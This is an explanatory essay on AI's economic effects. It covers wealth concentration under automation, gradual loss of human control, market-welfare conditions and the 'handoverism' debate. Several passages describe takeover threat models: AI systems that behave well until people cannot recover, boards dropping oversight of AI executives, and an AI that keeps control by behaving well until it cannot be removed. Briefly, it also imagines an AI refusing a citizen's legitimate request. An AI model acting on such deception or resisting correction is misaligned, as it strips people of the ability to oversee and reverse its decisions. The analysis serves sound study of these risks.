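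In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), Barnett defends a peaceful future in which humanity's share of wealth and influence falls very low but individuals still prosper, as many aristocrats did during industrialisation. One reader doubted that AI systems would get so rich, because people start with all the wealth and AI workers would earn little more than it cost to run them. If so, people might keep a larger share than Barnett expects.

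### Savings in an economy that grows 20% or 30% a year

Suppose there are no taxes, prices stay constant, and an index fund, which owns a slice of every company, grows as fast as the economy. Someone who invests $50,000 and never touches it has $1.9 million after 20 years if growth is 20% a year, and $9.5 million if it is 30%. In both cases they own the same fraction of the economy as before.

If the $50,000 sits in an account that pays 5%, it becomes $133,000. The saver is more than twice as rich, but their share of the economy's wealth falls to 7% of its original size if the economy grows 20% a year, and to 1.4% if it grows 30%.

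People without wages or benefits would also have to live on their savings. If they start with S dollars, withdraw $30,000 at the end of each year and earn a return of g, then after t years they have

30,000/g + (S − 30,000/g) × (1 + g)ᵗ

At 20% growth, 30,000/g is $150,000, which earns exactly $30,000 a year. People with less than that will run out of money, while those with more will keep getting richer. At 30% growth, the threshold is $100,000.

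| Savings at the start | After 20 years of 20% growth | Share of the economy, compared with the start | After 20 years of 30% growth | Share of the economy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Nothing (runs out in year 7) | 0% | $100,000 | 0.5% |
| $200,000 | $2.1 million | 27% | $19.1 million | 50% |
| $1,000,000 | $32.7 million | 85% | $171.1 million | 90% |

At 20% growth, the person with $200,000 becomes ten times richer but still loses almost three quarters of their share. The millionaire earns the same return but loses much less, because the $30,000 each of them spends a year is 15% of the smaller fund and only 3% of the larger one. Cheaper goods would help. If a person can live on $10,000 a year, the threshold at 20% growth falls to $50,000.

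Many people would start below any of these thresholds. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no stocks in 2022. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and homes do not help to build robots.

Hanson proposes insurance for people who own little besides their ability to work. *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, on Overcoming Bias, describes a plan to split shares in a diversified fund into two kinds of ticket. One kind becomes a full share only if automation suddenly takes most jobs by a set date, and the other only if it does not. Workers would buy the first kind, and investors who thought the event unlikely would buy the second.

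Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. But at that price a fair payout is $30,000, or one year's pay. A worker would have to pay about $1,500 a year to receive the $150,000 needed in the 20% economy. The fund would also have to keep its value through the upheaval.

### Why inequality could keep growing

In the savings table, everyone earns the same return, but Trammell and Patel expect the rich to earn higher returns. They start from economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and get better returns.

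Trammell and Patel think Piketty was probably wrong about the past. When owners accumulated more machines, each machine earned less and workers earned more, because extra machines were of little use without more workers to operate them. Full automation would end this effect, since machines would no longer need workers.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone owned the same mix of assets, income inequality would rise to about 0.75 as wages became negligible. But company shares are more concentrated than other wealth, so they suggest a figure such as 0.95. The highest on record for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

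Inequality would stop rising at that point only if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Large investors can buy into promising private companies that are closed to most savers, and private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries would fall behind too. They have been catching up by importing machines and know-how that make their workers more productive, but this would no longer help much if machines did not need workers.

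Attitudes to risk would matter as well. The Kelly rule is a formula for how much to stake to make wealth grow fastest in the long run. Suppose a bet doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it 40% of the time. An investor who stakes half of their wealth each time gains 10% a round on average, but a few lucky winners account for that average, and a typical investor loses about 3% a round. Under the Kelly rule, the investor would stake a fifth, and a typical investor who does so gains about 2% a round. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly this way eventually own almost everything.

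Trammell and Patel conclude that wealth would eventually concentrate among those who start out richest, save the most, take the right risks and can bind their heirs to do the same. They think only a steep tax on capital, coordinated between countries, could prevent this.

### Replies to Trammell and Patel

Brian Albrecht replied in Economic Forces that labour's share might well settle above zero, in which case people without capital could still sell their labour. Trammell himself later told Patel, in a June 2026 interview, that full automation could in theory either raise or lower capital's share. If people soon had all the machine-made goods they wanted, they might spend the rest of their money on human performers and carers.

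In the same interview, Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, described an experiment that shows some demand for human work. People bidding real money for a one-off art print offered much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When they heard there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print but no less for the AI one. Imas thinks they were paying for a connection with the artist. That suggests a premium for human work that would be hard to earn on a mass scale.

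Trammell still expects most spending to go to what machines produce, because they keep providing new things to buy. A medieval Mongolian might have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, yurts and yogurt, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead people found other things to want, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

Others have replied that inequality might not matter. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Dos Capital* (2026) that he would happily accept freedom from ageing and a thousand times more wealth, even if other people owned galaxies. The economist Tom Holden objected that inequality matters in what people consume, not in what they own. Patel disagrees and, according to Mowshowitz, finds it hard to justify Larry Page's heirs owning galaxies even if everyone else has $10 million a year.

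Holden's distinction works for living standards but not for control. Someone with $10 million a year to spend can buy almost anything they personally need and still have no say in what the other owners' machines build. Mowshowitz accepts this as the good argument against extreme inequality, because enough wealth soon becomes power.

Several critics reject the whole scenario. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky mocked the idea that superhuman AI would care about human property law, comparing a legal title to an index card waved at the sea. The technology analyst Ben Thompson found it odd that such capable AI would remain under human control and the property laws of 2025. Séb Krier argued more generally that long-range predictions depend on many assumptions. Eight independent assumptions that are each 90% likely have only a 43% chance of all being true.

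### People in charge, but very few of them

Even if the ownership argument is correct, nearly everyone could still be left without control. If 20 families owned almost all the machines and the machines obeyed them, people would run the economy, but billions of others would have no more say than if AI systems ran it.

Ownership is already very uneven. The wealthiest 1% of American households held 54% of the publicly traded stock that households owned in 2023, and the poorer half held 1%, according to Trammell and Patel. The wealthiest 1% could outvote all the other households if they acted together. Today, even the largest owners need employees willing to carry out their plans, and obedient machines would remove that check.

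*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Barnett and colleagues think the rich are politically weaker than people suppose, because the rich have failed to abolish progressive taxes and large welfare programmes. But that record comes from countries where most adults work and governments and owners depend on them.

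### What the ownership case depends on

Mowshowitz lists several assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated, including that people remain the main holders of capital and can still make sensible investments when AI systems far outthink them. Together with the arguments of Hanson, Barnett and Assadi, they give the following premises:

- Courts and governments go on enforcing people's claims, however large the claims become and however little the owners contribute.
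- People keep most of the capital as new companies and new kinds of asset replace the old ones.
- Owning a machine or a share in a company lets people direct what it does, as well as collect the income.
- Owners can tell whether the AI systems that manage their property are doing what they want.
- AI systems either obey their owners or have more to gain from trade than from seizure, and none becomes powerful enough to do without everyone else's trust.
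- Enough people own enough capital, or receive enough from those who do, for control by owners to mean control by more than a few.

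## The case that control slips away without anyone seizing it

People could own the machines and still lose control of them without a theft, a rebellion or a change in the law. Firms, governments and households might hand one decision after another to AI systems because each handover benefits them, until people can no longer take the decisions back. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if the AI systems follow every instruction.

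### From a battery company to a production web

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander illustrated how people could lose control of an economy in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), using an imagined company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first, its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and a parent buys one of the cars to drive a child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, because each replacement raises profits. An automated fund buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies, in an economy that keeps growing but no longer serves anyone.

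In Alexander's simplest case, one company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and the two trade with each other forever.

Alexander also raised the objection that firms that ignore their customers fail. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to those companies, so every company should serve people, directly or indirectly. A closed loop of companies trading only with each other could form only by accident. Alexander thought such accidents were possible, since two pricing programs had once pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. Small errors could also add up. If 100 companies stand between a household and a mine, and each passes on 99% of what its customer wants, only 37% gets through. But households that don't get what they want stop paying, which corrects the errors as long as most of the money comes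 from households.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explained why the errors might grow. AI systems can learn by trial and error to reach any goal that people can measure quickly. For example, a system could test thousands of messages to find which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it could not test in the same way whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. As AI improves, measurable goals such as profit could therefore crowd out the things they were meant to represent. A company might raise its profit by manipulating customers and influencing regulators. People would correct the measures for a while, then come to depend on AI for the corrections too. Meanwhile, people would be getting richer, and experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong.

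Christiano also described a more sudden ending, in which some AI systems seek influence for themselves, behave well while it helps them, and then stop behaving well during a war or disaster when people can't recover. Christiano still thought it more likely that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published by the AI researcher Andrew Critch in 2021, describes a scenario in which competition leads people to lose control of the economy to a "production web" of automated companies. It begins when companies buy software to help their managers and then let it manage. Companies that hold back lose business. Automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities increasingly trade with each other, because they close deals faster than companies that wait for people. They retire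 their workers on generous terms and sell plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can prove harm in court. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then use up resources that people need but machines don't, including farmland, water and oxygen.

In a second version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or fall behind. All three versions end the same way. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead, and anyone who wanders off will catch up, but the group still gets there. If Critch is right, fixing one AI system or one company would achieve little, because another would take its place.

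Christiano did not find this convincing. Shareholders want returns they can use, so if each company's AI system really worked for its shareholders, it would keep paying them. A system that pleases its owner day to day while drifting away from what the owner wants is misaligned, and preventing that is already a central aim of AI safety research.

Critch replied that the drift could come from the owners' own orders. A board meets its AI chief executive regularly at first, finds that the meetings slow the company down, and tells the AI to carry on without meeting. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. The board accepts this because rival boards are doing the same, although all would prefer to slow down together. This reply answers Christiano only if skipping the meetings gives a company a large advantage and the boards cannot agree to stop skipping them.

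### How an economy comes to serve people

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to governments and culture, and give two reasons why these and the economy have served people tolerably well so far. The first, which they call explicit alignment, is people's deliberate influence, such as strikes and boycotts. The second, implicit alignment, comes from the economy's dependence on people's work and judgement. A mining company, for instance, needs healthy, trained and willing miners, so it has to pay wages that can support a town, whatever its directors think of the town. If robots do the mining, the company no longer has that reason to support the town, even though nobody decided to harm it.

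The full argument consists of six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems aligned both explicitly and implicitly.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively.
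5. Problems in one system can make the others worse, as when a company uses its profits to change the law.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

Critics have questioned the claim that problems spread, arguing that the economy, the state and culture start out in reasonable condition and might keep each other that way. People with money can pay for news and art that serve them, and vote for governments that protect their money. Kulveit answers that influence does not always follow money, since anonymous social media accounts run by people with very little money can change the minds of the very rich. Ideas that favour handing power to AI could spread in the same way, even among people who would lose by it. Kulveit and colleagues also point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades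 using its money to shape laws and attitudes. But many countries eventually restricted smoking, so the example shows that problems can spread between systems, but not that they spread faster than people can repair them.

### Four pressures to hand over decisions

Kulveit and colleagues expect four pressures to make firms rely on AI. The first is competition, since firms that let AI systems choose investments and suppliers may make better and faster decisions than firms that insist on human oversight.

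AI systems are also easy to copy, so investors may prefer companies that can expand without hiring.

Gaps in regulation make AI even cheaper relative to human workers. Employers have to pay workers a minimum wage, make social security contributions and follow safety rules. In early 2025, Kulveit and colleagues found few equivalent costs for AI. Governments could close this gap by taxing AI or making its owners liable for the harm it causes.

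Finally, people may stop investing in human skills before AI can replace them. A student who expects AI to read medical scans within ten years may decide not to become a radiologist. If enough students do the same, hospitals will have too few radiologists and will need the AI. The forecast could then be partly self-fulfilling, and returning to human work would take as long as training a new generation.

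### A firm that approves every investment

Suppose a company has $100 million, and an AI system puts it into one investment after another, each lasting ten days and earning 1%. A person must approve each investment, which takes five days while the money sits idle. The company completes about 24 investments a year, and its money grows by 27% a year. A rival starts with the same amount but lets its AI system invest without approval. It completes about 36 investments a year, and its money grows by 44% a year. After ten years, the first company has 11 times its original money and the rival has 38 times. The first company's share of their combined money has fallen from 50% to 23%.

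This assumes the person adds nothing. If approval prevents mistakes that would cost more than about a third of a percentage point per investment, the company that waits grows faster than its rival. The delay also would not slow the company's growth if the person could approve the next investment while the current one was running. The company could instead set limits in advance and have the person check only the largest investments. A law could also make every company wait, although foreign companies might ignore it.

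Competition therefore removes the person only if the AI system rarely makes costly mistakes, good opportunities disappear quickly, lighter supervision doesn't work and no rule binds the rivals. Even then, the slower company is 11 times richer than it was. It goes out of business only if it depends on something faster companies can take away, such as scarce chips or its investors' loyalty.

Defenders of the argument sometimes imagine a harsher contest between two teams, each made up of people and AI systems, in which only the more powerful team survives the week. One team tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. The other gives the same instruction but adds that people must stay in charge. The first team wins, and its people may no longer be in charge. But this result depends on the rule that the losing team doesn't survive.

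Christiano thought the cost of looking after people would be too small to matter for a very long time. If most owners reinvest 99% of their returns, but one reinvests 95% and lives on the rest, Christiano estimated that this owner's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. The fall is only 31% if the growth rate of each owner's wealth is proportional to the fraction of returns reinvested. People could lose far more through war or expropriation, and much sooner.

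If a company lets an AI system invest without approval, its owners still have control as long as they can judge what the system does and reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues expect this oversight to fail because AI systems will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. The argument depends heavily on that prediction, but they offer no test of it.

### Richer people with less say

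Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In one, relative disempowerment, people stay well off or get richer but decide less and less of what happens. They might live on dividends or government payments. But the paper cites Beren Millidge's warning that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution even though they owned capital. GDP might grow quickly while most economic activity went into building computers and running calculations that no person had asked for or could understand.

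Kulveit and colleagues compare this loss of control to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools and media have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures have little influence in the countries around them. People in an AI economy might likewise notice their loss of influence only when they tried to change something.

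In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer reliably get even what they need to live. AI-run companies might outbid them for land and energy, or producers might stop making things that only people need. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that entertainment could still be plentiful even after necessities became unaffordable.

Relative disempowerment does not automatically lead to absolute disempowerment. If people received only 1% of the output of an economy 1,000 times as large as today's, they would still have ten times today's total output. To become poor, they would have to lose almost everything, or the price of necessities would have to rise faster than their incomes. With only a 1% share, people might be unable to prevent either, but the small share would not by itself make them poor.

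### Whether obedient AI would warn people

Obedient AI could help people avoid this. Directors, shareholders and ministers could ask their AI systems where a plan would lead, and reject any plan that would leave them powerless. They would not need to be altruistic, since most powerful people want to keep their power. Each could also have an AI negotiate with the others on their behalf. A few governments control most of the world's military and economic strength, so they might agree to slow down if their own advisers told them they would otherwise die. They have avoided nuclear war in much the same way.

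Kulveit doubts that the AI systems would work for these people as individuals. A company's AI would serve the company, and a government's AI would serve the state. Even today's leaders often serve their institutions more than they direct them. In Kulveit's hypothetical example, a wise, obedient AI system tells a citizen that only a massive reform of government would help, but refuses to assist with anything that might destabilise the government and offers mental health advice instead.

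Other replies accept that the warnings would come but doubt that people would act on them. Leaders who stopped to think might lose to leaders who didn't. Some might knowingly let AI take over eventually in return for a century of wealth and power first. Even if all leaders wanted to slow down, they would have to agree on who should give up what. Obedient AI could make agreements easier to negotiate, but nobody has shown whether that would outweigh these obstacles.

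In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that governments would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they no longer needed, and that power could pass to a small number of officials, executives and owners. But he finds little argument in Kulveit and colleagues' paper that those few would lose power as well, unless their AI systems were misaligned. This is the least supported step in the case for gradual disempowerment, because the pressures the paper describes explain well how most people could lose influence to a few, but much less well how the few would lose it to nobody in particular.

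Kulveit compares those few to the British monarch. Officials still collect taxes in the monarch's name, but the monarch has almost no say in how the government spends them. A critic replied that English kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament fought Charles I and had him beheaded, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered it. The comparison therefore supports the idea that people can keep a title after losing the power behind it, but not that they lose the power without noticing.

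Estimates of the danger vary widely, even from the same person. In 2021 Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century. According to Kulveit and colleagues, in 2024 Critch estimated about a 50% chance that a gradual loss of control would lead to extinction after AGI is developed. Neither figure comes from a model that others could check.

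### What economists' models leave out

In 2026 Kulveit criticised economists for using assumptions about today's economy to model a very different one. A model reduces the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations, so building one is mostly a matter of choosing what to leave out. Kulveit's examples include Trammell and Patel's prediction of extreme inequality and the economist Daron Acemoglu's much more modest forecast of AI's effects.

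Kulveit would count some spending by AI systems as consumption, contrary to the common assumption that only people consume. If a company spends $1 million on computing power to design a drug, the computing power is an input, because patients are the final customers. If an AI system spent $1 million of its own on the same computing power to prove theorems that no person had asked for, the spending would serve the system's own goal, so Kulveit would count it as consumption whether or not the system felt anything. National accounts have no category for such spending, so official figures might record it as a business cost or an investment.

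The objection that firms must please human customers would be weaker if firms could prosper by selling to AI systems instead. But those systems would first need money they could spend for their own ends. Even without AI customers, companies could become less responsive to what people want if automated funds kept reinvesting the profits and no owner told them to stop.

Economists also usually assume that people's preferences are fairly stable. Kulveit compares people living with far more capable AI to a five-year-old living with adults. Parents can change many of a child's preferences, sometimes just by explaining what will happen. If AI systems could do this to adults, consumers getting what they wanted would be weak evidence that the economy served them. The law might have to protect adults' minds in some of the ways it now protects children's.

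Models of competition also require a count of the competitors. If one AI system runs as a million copies with the same goals, it is unclear whether they count as a million traders or one. The copies might compete, or they might act together like a monopoly without signing an agreement.

One reader pointed out that AI consumers and changeable preferences do not undermine economists' predictions of explosive growth or a falling labour share. Kulveit's criticism matters more for claims about whom the growth would serve.

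Like Krier, Kulveit warns that a forecast that depends on many assumptions is unlikely to come true. The argument for gradual disempowerment has the same weakness. If each of its six claims had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true would be only 26%. The real chance could be higher because the claims support each other.

### When a market outcome counts as good for people

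The standard argument that markets serve people rests on the first welfare theorem. Under strict conditions, the theorem states, a competitive market reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. If people would prefer a different bundle of goods, it must cost more than they can afford, or they would have bought it already. An outcome that was better for some people and worse for none would therefore cost more, at market prices, than anything the economy could produce.

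Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, asks when this proof still works if AI systems make many of the choices. Perrier distinguishes AI tools, which choose nothing for themselves, from delegates, which choose on someone's behalf. Perrier also allows for systems whose own welfare counts, because they make their own economic decisions or because they may be conscious, but doesn't claim that any exist today.

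The proof works if the economy meets seven conditions:

- Society has settled in advance whose welfare counts.
- Rights that affect people's welfare have a price, or the law assigns or protects them.
- Delegates choose what their principals would want, or something such as liability corrects the difference.
- Nobody can manipulate other people's beliefs or wishes without paying for it or answering to a regulator.
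- Buyers can tell what they are getting, where it came from and who is liable.
- Buyers choose the best they can afford, and no trader can move prices alone.
- People would always like a little more of something, and small changes in what they have do not make their welfare jump.

Delegation can fail when an AI shopping agent has learned a buyer's tastes imperfectly. Two laptops cost the same, and the buyer would give laptop A 10 points and laptop B 7. The agent gives A 8 points and B 9, so it buys B, and the buyer loses 3 points. Perrier proves that the loss cannot be larger than the gap between the agent's errors. Here the agent rates A 2 points too low and B 2 points too high, so the buyer could lose at most 4 points. If agents hire other agents, the errors can add up along the chain, as in Alexander's chain of companies, but they can also cancel out.

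Markets can fail people in other ways while still looking healthy. A company might use AI to make customers want more of its cheap service than they otherwise would. Or AI-generated certificates might make fake goods look genuine, so that they sell at the same price as real ones.

When a condition fails, the theorem no longer guarantees an efficient outcome, but the outcome may still be good. Real markets have never fully met even the original conditions. Perrier expects AI to make the failures larger and more common, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the theorem.

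Even if the economy were guaranteed to be efficient, people could still end up with very little. An economy in which 20 families own everything can be efficient, because giving anyone else more would leave those families with less. If the welfare of AI systems also counted, an economy in which they consumed almost everything could be efficient for the same reason.

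## The case for letting AI systems direct the economy

Those who warn about gradual disempowerment assume that people should stay in charge, but not everyone agrees. Some think AI systems would run the economy better for humanity than humanity does. Others see AI systems as successors whose own interests count. Others would prefer that people keep control but think a handover is unavoidable, so they want to manage it well.

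### "Handoverism"

The word "handoverism" spread in November 2026. In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) uses it for the idea that humanity survives but trusts AI to direct its future. She had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and found the idea common there. An engineer at a large AI lab told her that he did not prefer permanent rule by a benevolent AI, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) existed, and he feared extinction more. Other people saw such rule as one of the better outcomes, and a few would accept the end of humanity if something better replaced it.

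Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the labs, and a larger share of people in core jobs inside them, hold some version of handoverism. The estimate is a newcomer's impression from conversations, so it shows little more than that the view isn't rare.

Scott Alexander, who in 2016 imagined the battery company that ended up serving nobody, defended a form of handover in an October 2026 essay. As Parekh explains, Alexander separates handoverism from successionism, the view that AI should rule the Earth even at people's expense. Handoverists still put human interests first but think AI systems that share those interests may serve them best by being in control. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose humanity's direction than keep giving it orders. Teslo doubts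 that anyone could ever establish that an AI system was fully aligned.

### Better decisions than people make

Supporters often use self-driving cars as an analogy. They argue that once statistics show the cars crash less than human drivers, people should drive much less. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, describes how Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and others extend this reasoning. In this view, if AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, or even unethical.

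The comparison works for decisions that resemble driving. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, researchers can count crashes per million miles, and a city can ban the cars if the numbers get worse. An economy has no equivalent of the crash rate. If one plan would add two years to the average life and another would let most people live near their families, statistics can't show which is better until people decide how much they care about each. There is also only one world economy, so nobody could run half of it under AI direction and compare the halves. Smaller trials, in a company or a city's bus network, would be informative but would leave out most of what makes directing a whole economy difficult.

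### Amodei's passage and its reception

The best-known sketch of an economy directed by AI is a single sentence in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei expects people to stay economically useful for a while, even slightly past the point where AI outperforms them. In the long run, he thinks AI will become so capable and cheap that the present economic system no longer makes sense. He lists possible replacements, including a universal basic income and a capitalist economy of AI systems. The systems would decide what made sense to reward and give people resources accordingly, using judgement ultimately derived from human values.

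Amodei puts this forward very tentatively. He introduces it with "It could be" and also offers alternatives, including a points system from science fiction and the possibility that people remain economically valuable. He writes that all these ideas have "tons of possible problems", that nobody can know without much experimentation whether they make sense, and that people will have to prevent exploitative outcomes. He calls the section's brevity a sign that he lacks clear answers.

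Two years later, critics read the passage as a plan. On 16 November 2026 the venture capitalist Bill Gurley cited it in a widely shared post on handoverism, and Parekh called the idea "handoverism, applied to your paycheck". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither named Anthropic. On 25 November, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, objected that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, not to robots.

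Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that efficiency never justifies giving up self-determination (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task from start to finish, such as designing a cancer drug.

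The reply did not convince everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address earlier remarks, including one from February about wanting to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public and suggests that much of the criticism comes from OpenAI, a competitor.

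The 2024 passage is weak evidence that Amodei wants a handover, since he lists it among several options and endorses none. But his distinction between governing and completing tasks is hard to maintain in an economy. Choosing investments is a task, and an AI system can do it from start to finish. If AI systems did it for every large fund, together they would decide where most capital went, even though nobody had asked them to govern.

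People would not control the economy just because the AI systems directing it had values derived from humans. Suppose the systems in Amodei's sketch reward people for caring for their neighbours, but most people would rather the money went to scientists. If people can change the rule, they have delegated the decision, but otherwise they depend on the systems' generosity.

### AI systems as descendants

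The economist Robin Hanson has long compared advanced AI systems with descendants. Each generation leaves the world to people whose values it did not choose and whose way of life might have horrified their ancestors. Over enough time, biological descendants could drift as far from today's values as AI systems might. On this view, much of the fear of AI is fear of the future, which people would have reason to feel even without AI.

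Successionists go further. Teslo quotes the writer Ginevra Lily Davis, who describes humans as an intermediary step, a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main one. Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, argues more moderately that AI should fit human needs but humanity should also adapt to AI's.

Hanson's comparison is useful against anyone who expects human values to stay as they are, but it is less convincing as a reason to give up control now. Parents lose power mostly by growing old, whereas a handover to AI could take it from billions of people in the middle of their lives. Grandchildren will also need food, air and somewhere to live, so an economy that serves them has to keep providing what people need, while one that serves AI systems would have to provide chips and electricity.

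How much AI systems' interests should count depends on whether they have any, and nobody has settled that. Suppose there were ten trillion AI systems, each with as much welfare as a person. Eight billion people would then have less than 0.1% of all welfare. Anyone who judged policies only by total welfare would have to prefer one that made the AI systems 0.1% better off, even if it killed every human. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) fears that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AI systems.

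A defender of human control can reply that counting AI systems' interests doesn't require adding them up in this way. Most people think animals' suffering matters without concluding that the interests of enough chickens would outweigh those of a village. AI systems might likewise deserve protection from cruelty, or even some legal rights, without deserving to run the economy. Uncertainty about whether they feel anything is also a reason to wait. If people gave nearly all resources to systems that turned out to feel nothing, they would have given up their own future for nobody's benefit. If they waited, systems that do have welfare might suffer in the meantime, but people could still change course.

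### Whether a handover is unavoidable

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks most of the AI industry has quietly accepted that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. At a lecture covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he argued that people in the industry accept this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he urged the audience to reject the consensus.

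Mowshowitz also dislikes handover, but apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he has seen strikes him as worse or unstable. For example, the computer scientist Boaz Barak suggests that people could stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz replies that this would require capping the speed of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce a cap.

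Under this argument, handover is unavoidable only if companies build superintelligence, and people decide whether that happens. Teslo has met people in San Francisco who want someone outside the industry to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. That suggests a coordination problem between companies and countries, like the one facing Critch's boards of directors. Such problems are hard, but governments have solved some of them. Calling handover inevitable could also make it more likely, if it discouraged people from trying to prevent it.

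### Consent and the chance to change course

Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, objects that AI companies already deploy extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. Teslo likewise finds it hard to see where most of humanity would have a chance to agree to rule by AI. Williams says handing control to AI is extremely unpopular outside the AI community.

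Supporters could answer that no economic system has ever had everyone's consent, and that voters could choose in a referendum to let AI direct the economy. That would be much better than a decision by a few companies. Still, voters can remove a bad president after four years, while a permanent handover would bind people who voted against it and people not yet born.

Suppose that, over 20 years, an economy directed by people would produce 100 units a year of whatever they value. Directed by an AI system, it would produce 150 units a year if the system is as good as it seems, and nothing if it is not.

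| | If people can take control back after a year | If they can never take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the system is good | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Loss if the system is bad | 100 | 2,000 |
| Chance of a good system needed to justify the risk | More than 9% | More than 67% |

People who are only moderately confident in AI therefore have good reason to try letting it direct the economy, but little reason to make the arrangement permanent. A trial protects them only if they detect a bad system in time, and a system that aimed to keep control could behave well until nobody could take control back.

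Defenders of handing control to AI can point out that human rule carries permanent risks too. Twenty families who controlled obedient machines might also be impossible to remove, and a benevolent AI that no tyrant could switch off might protect people better. This is a real advantage, but it would also mean that no one could correct the AI if it turned out not to be benevolent.

### Descendants or invaders

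In a conversation published on 27 November 2026, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed how AI systems would treat people once the systems were in charge. Erdil co-wrote *Life after work* and is now at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo is at the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios about the future of AI. They considered whether superintelligence would be more like descendants or invaders, whether it would care about people by default, and whether AI systems would become less nice as they gained power.

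Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosted the conversation, identifies an important crux in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*: how well AI systems that vastly outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and how much it matters that today's systems mostly seem nice. Erdil and Kokotajlo also differ on timing. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo above 50%. Kokotajlo expects that, unless AI companies slow down substantially, misaligned systems will probably be in control within a couple of years. Both think civilisation needs a plan that makes sense, whichever of them is right.

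How quickly AI takes on responsibility affects how much people can learn from present behaviour. If the change takes decades, they can watch how each generation of systems behaves when it gets a little more power. If it takes less than two years, they will have to extrapolate from far weaker systems that people can still retrain or switch off.

Even a perfect record would leave considerable uncertainty about how an AI system will behave. If a system makes 10,000 independent decisions without any act of bad faith, a statistician can be 95% confident that the true rate of such acts is below about 0.03%. At a billion decisions a year, that rate would still allow up to about 300,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that future decisions will resemble past ones, but a handover would change the circumstances by removing people's power to intervene.

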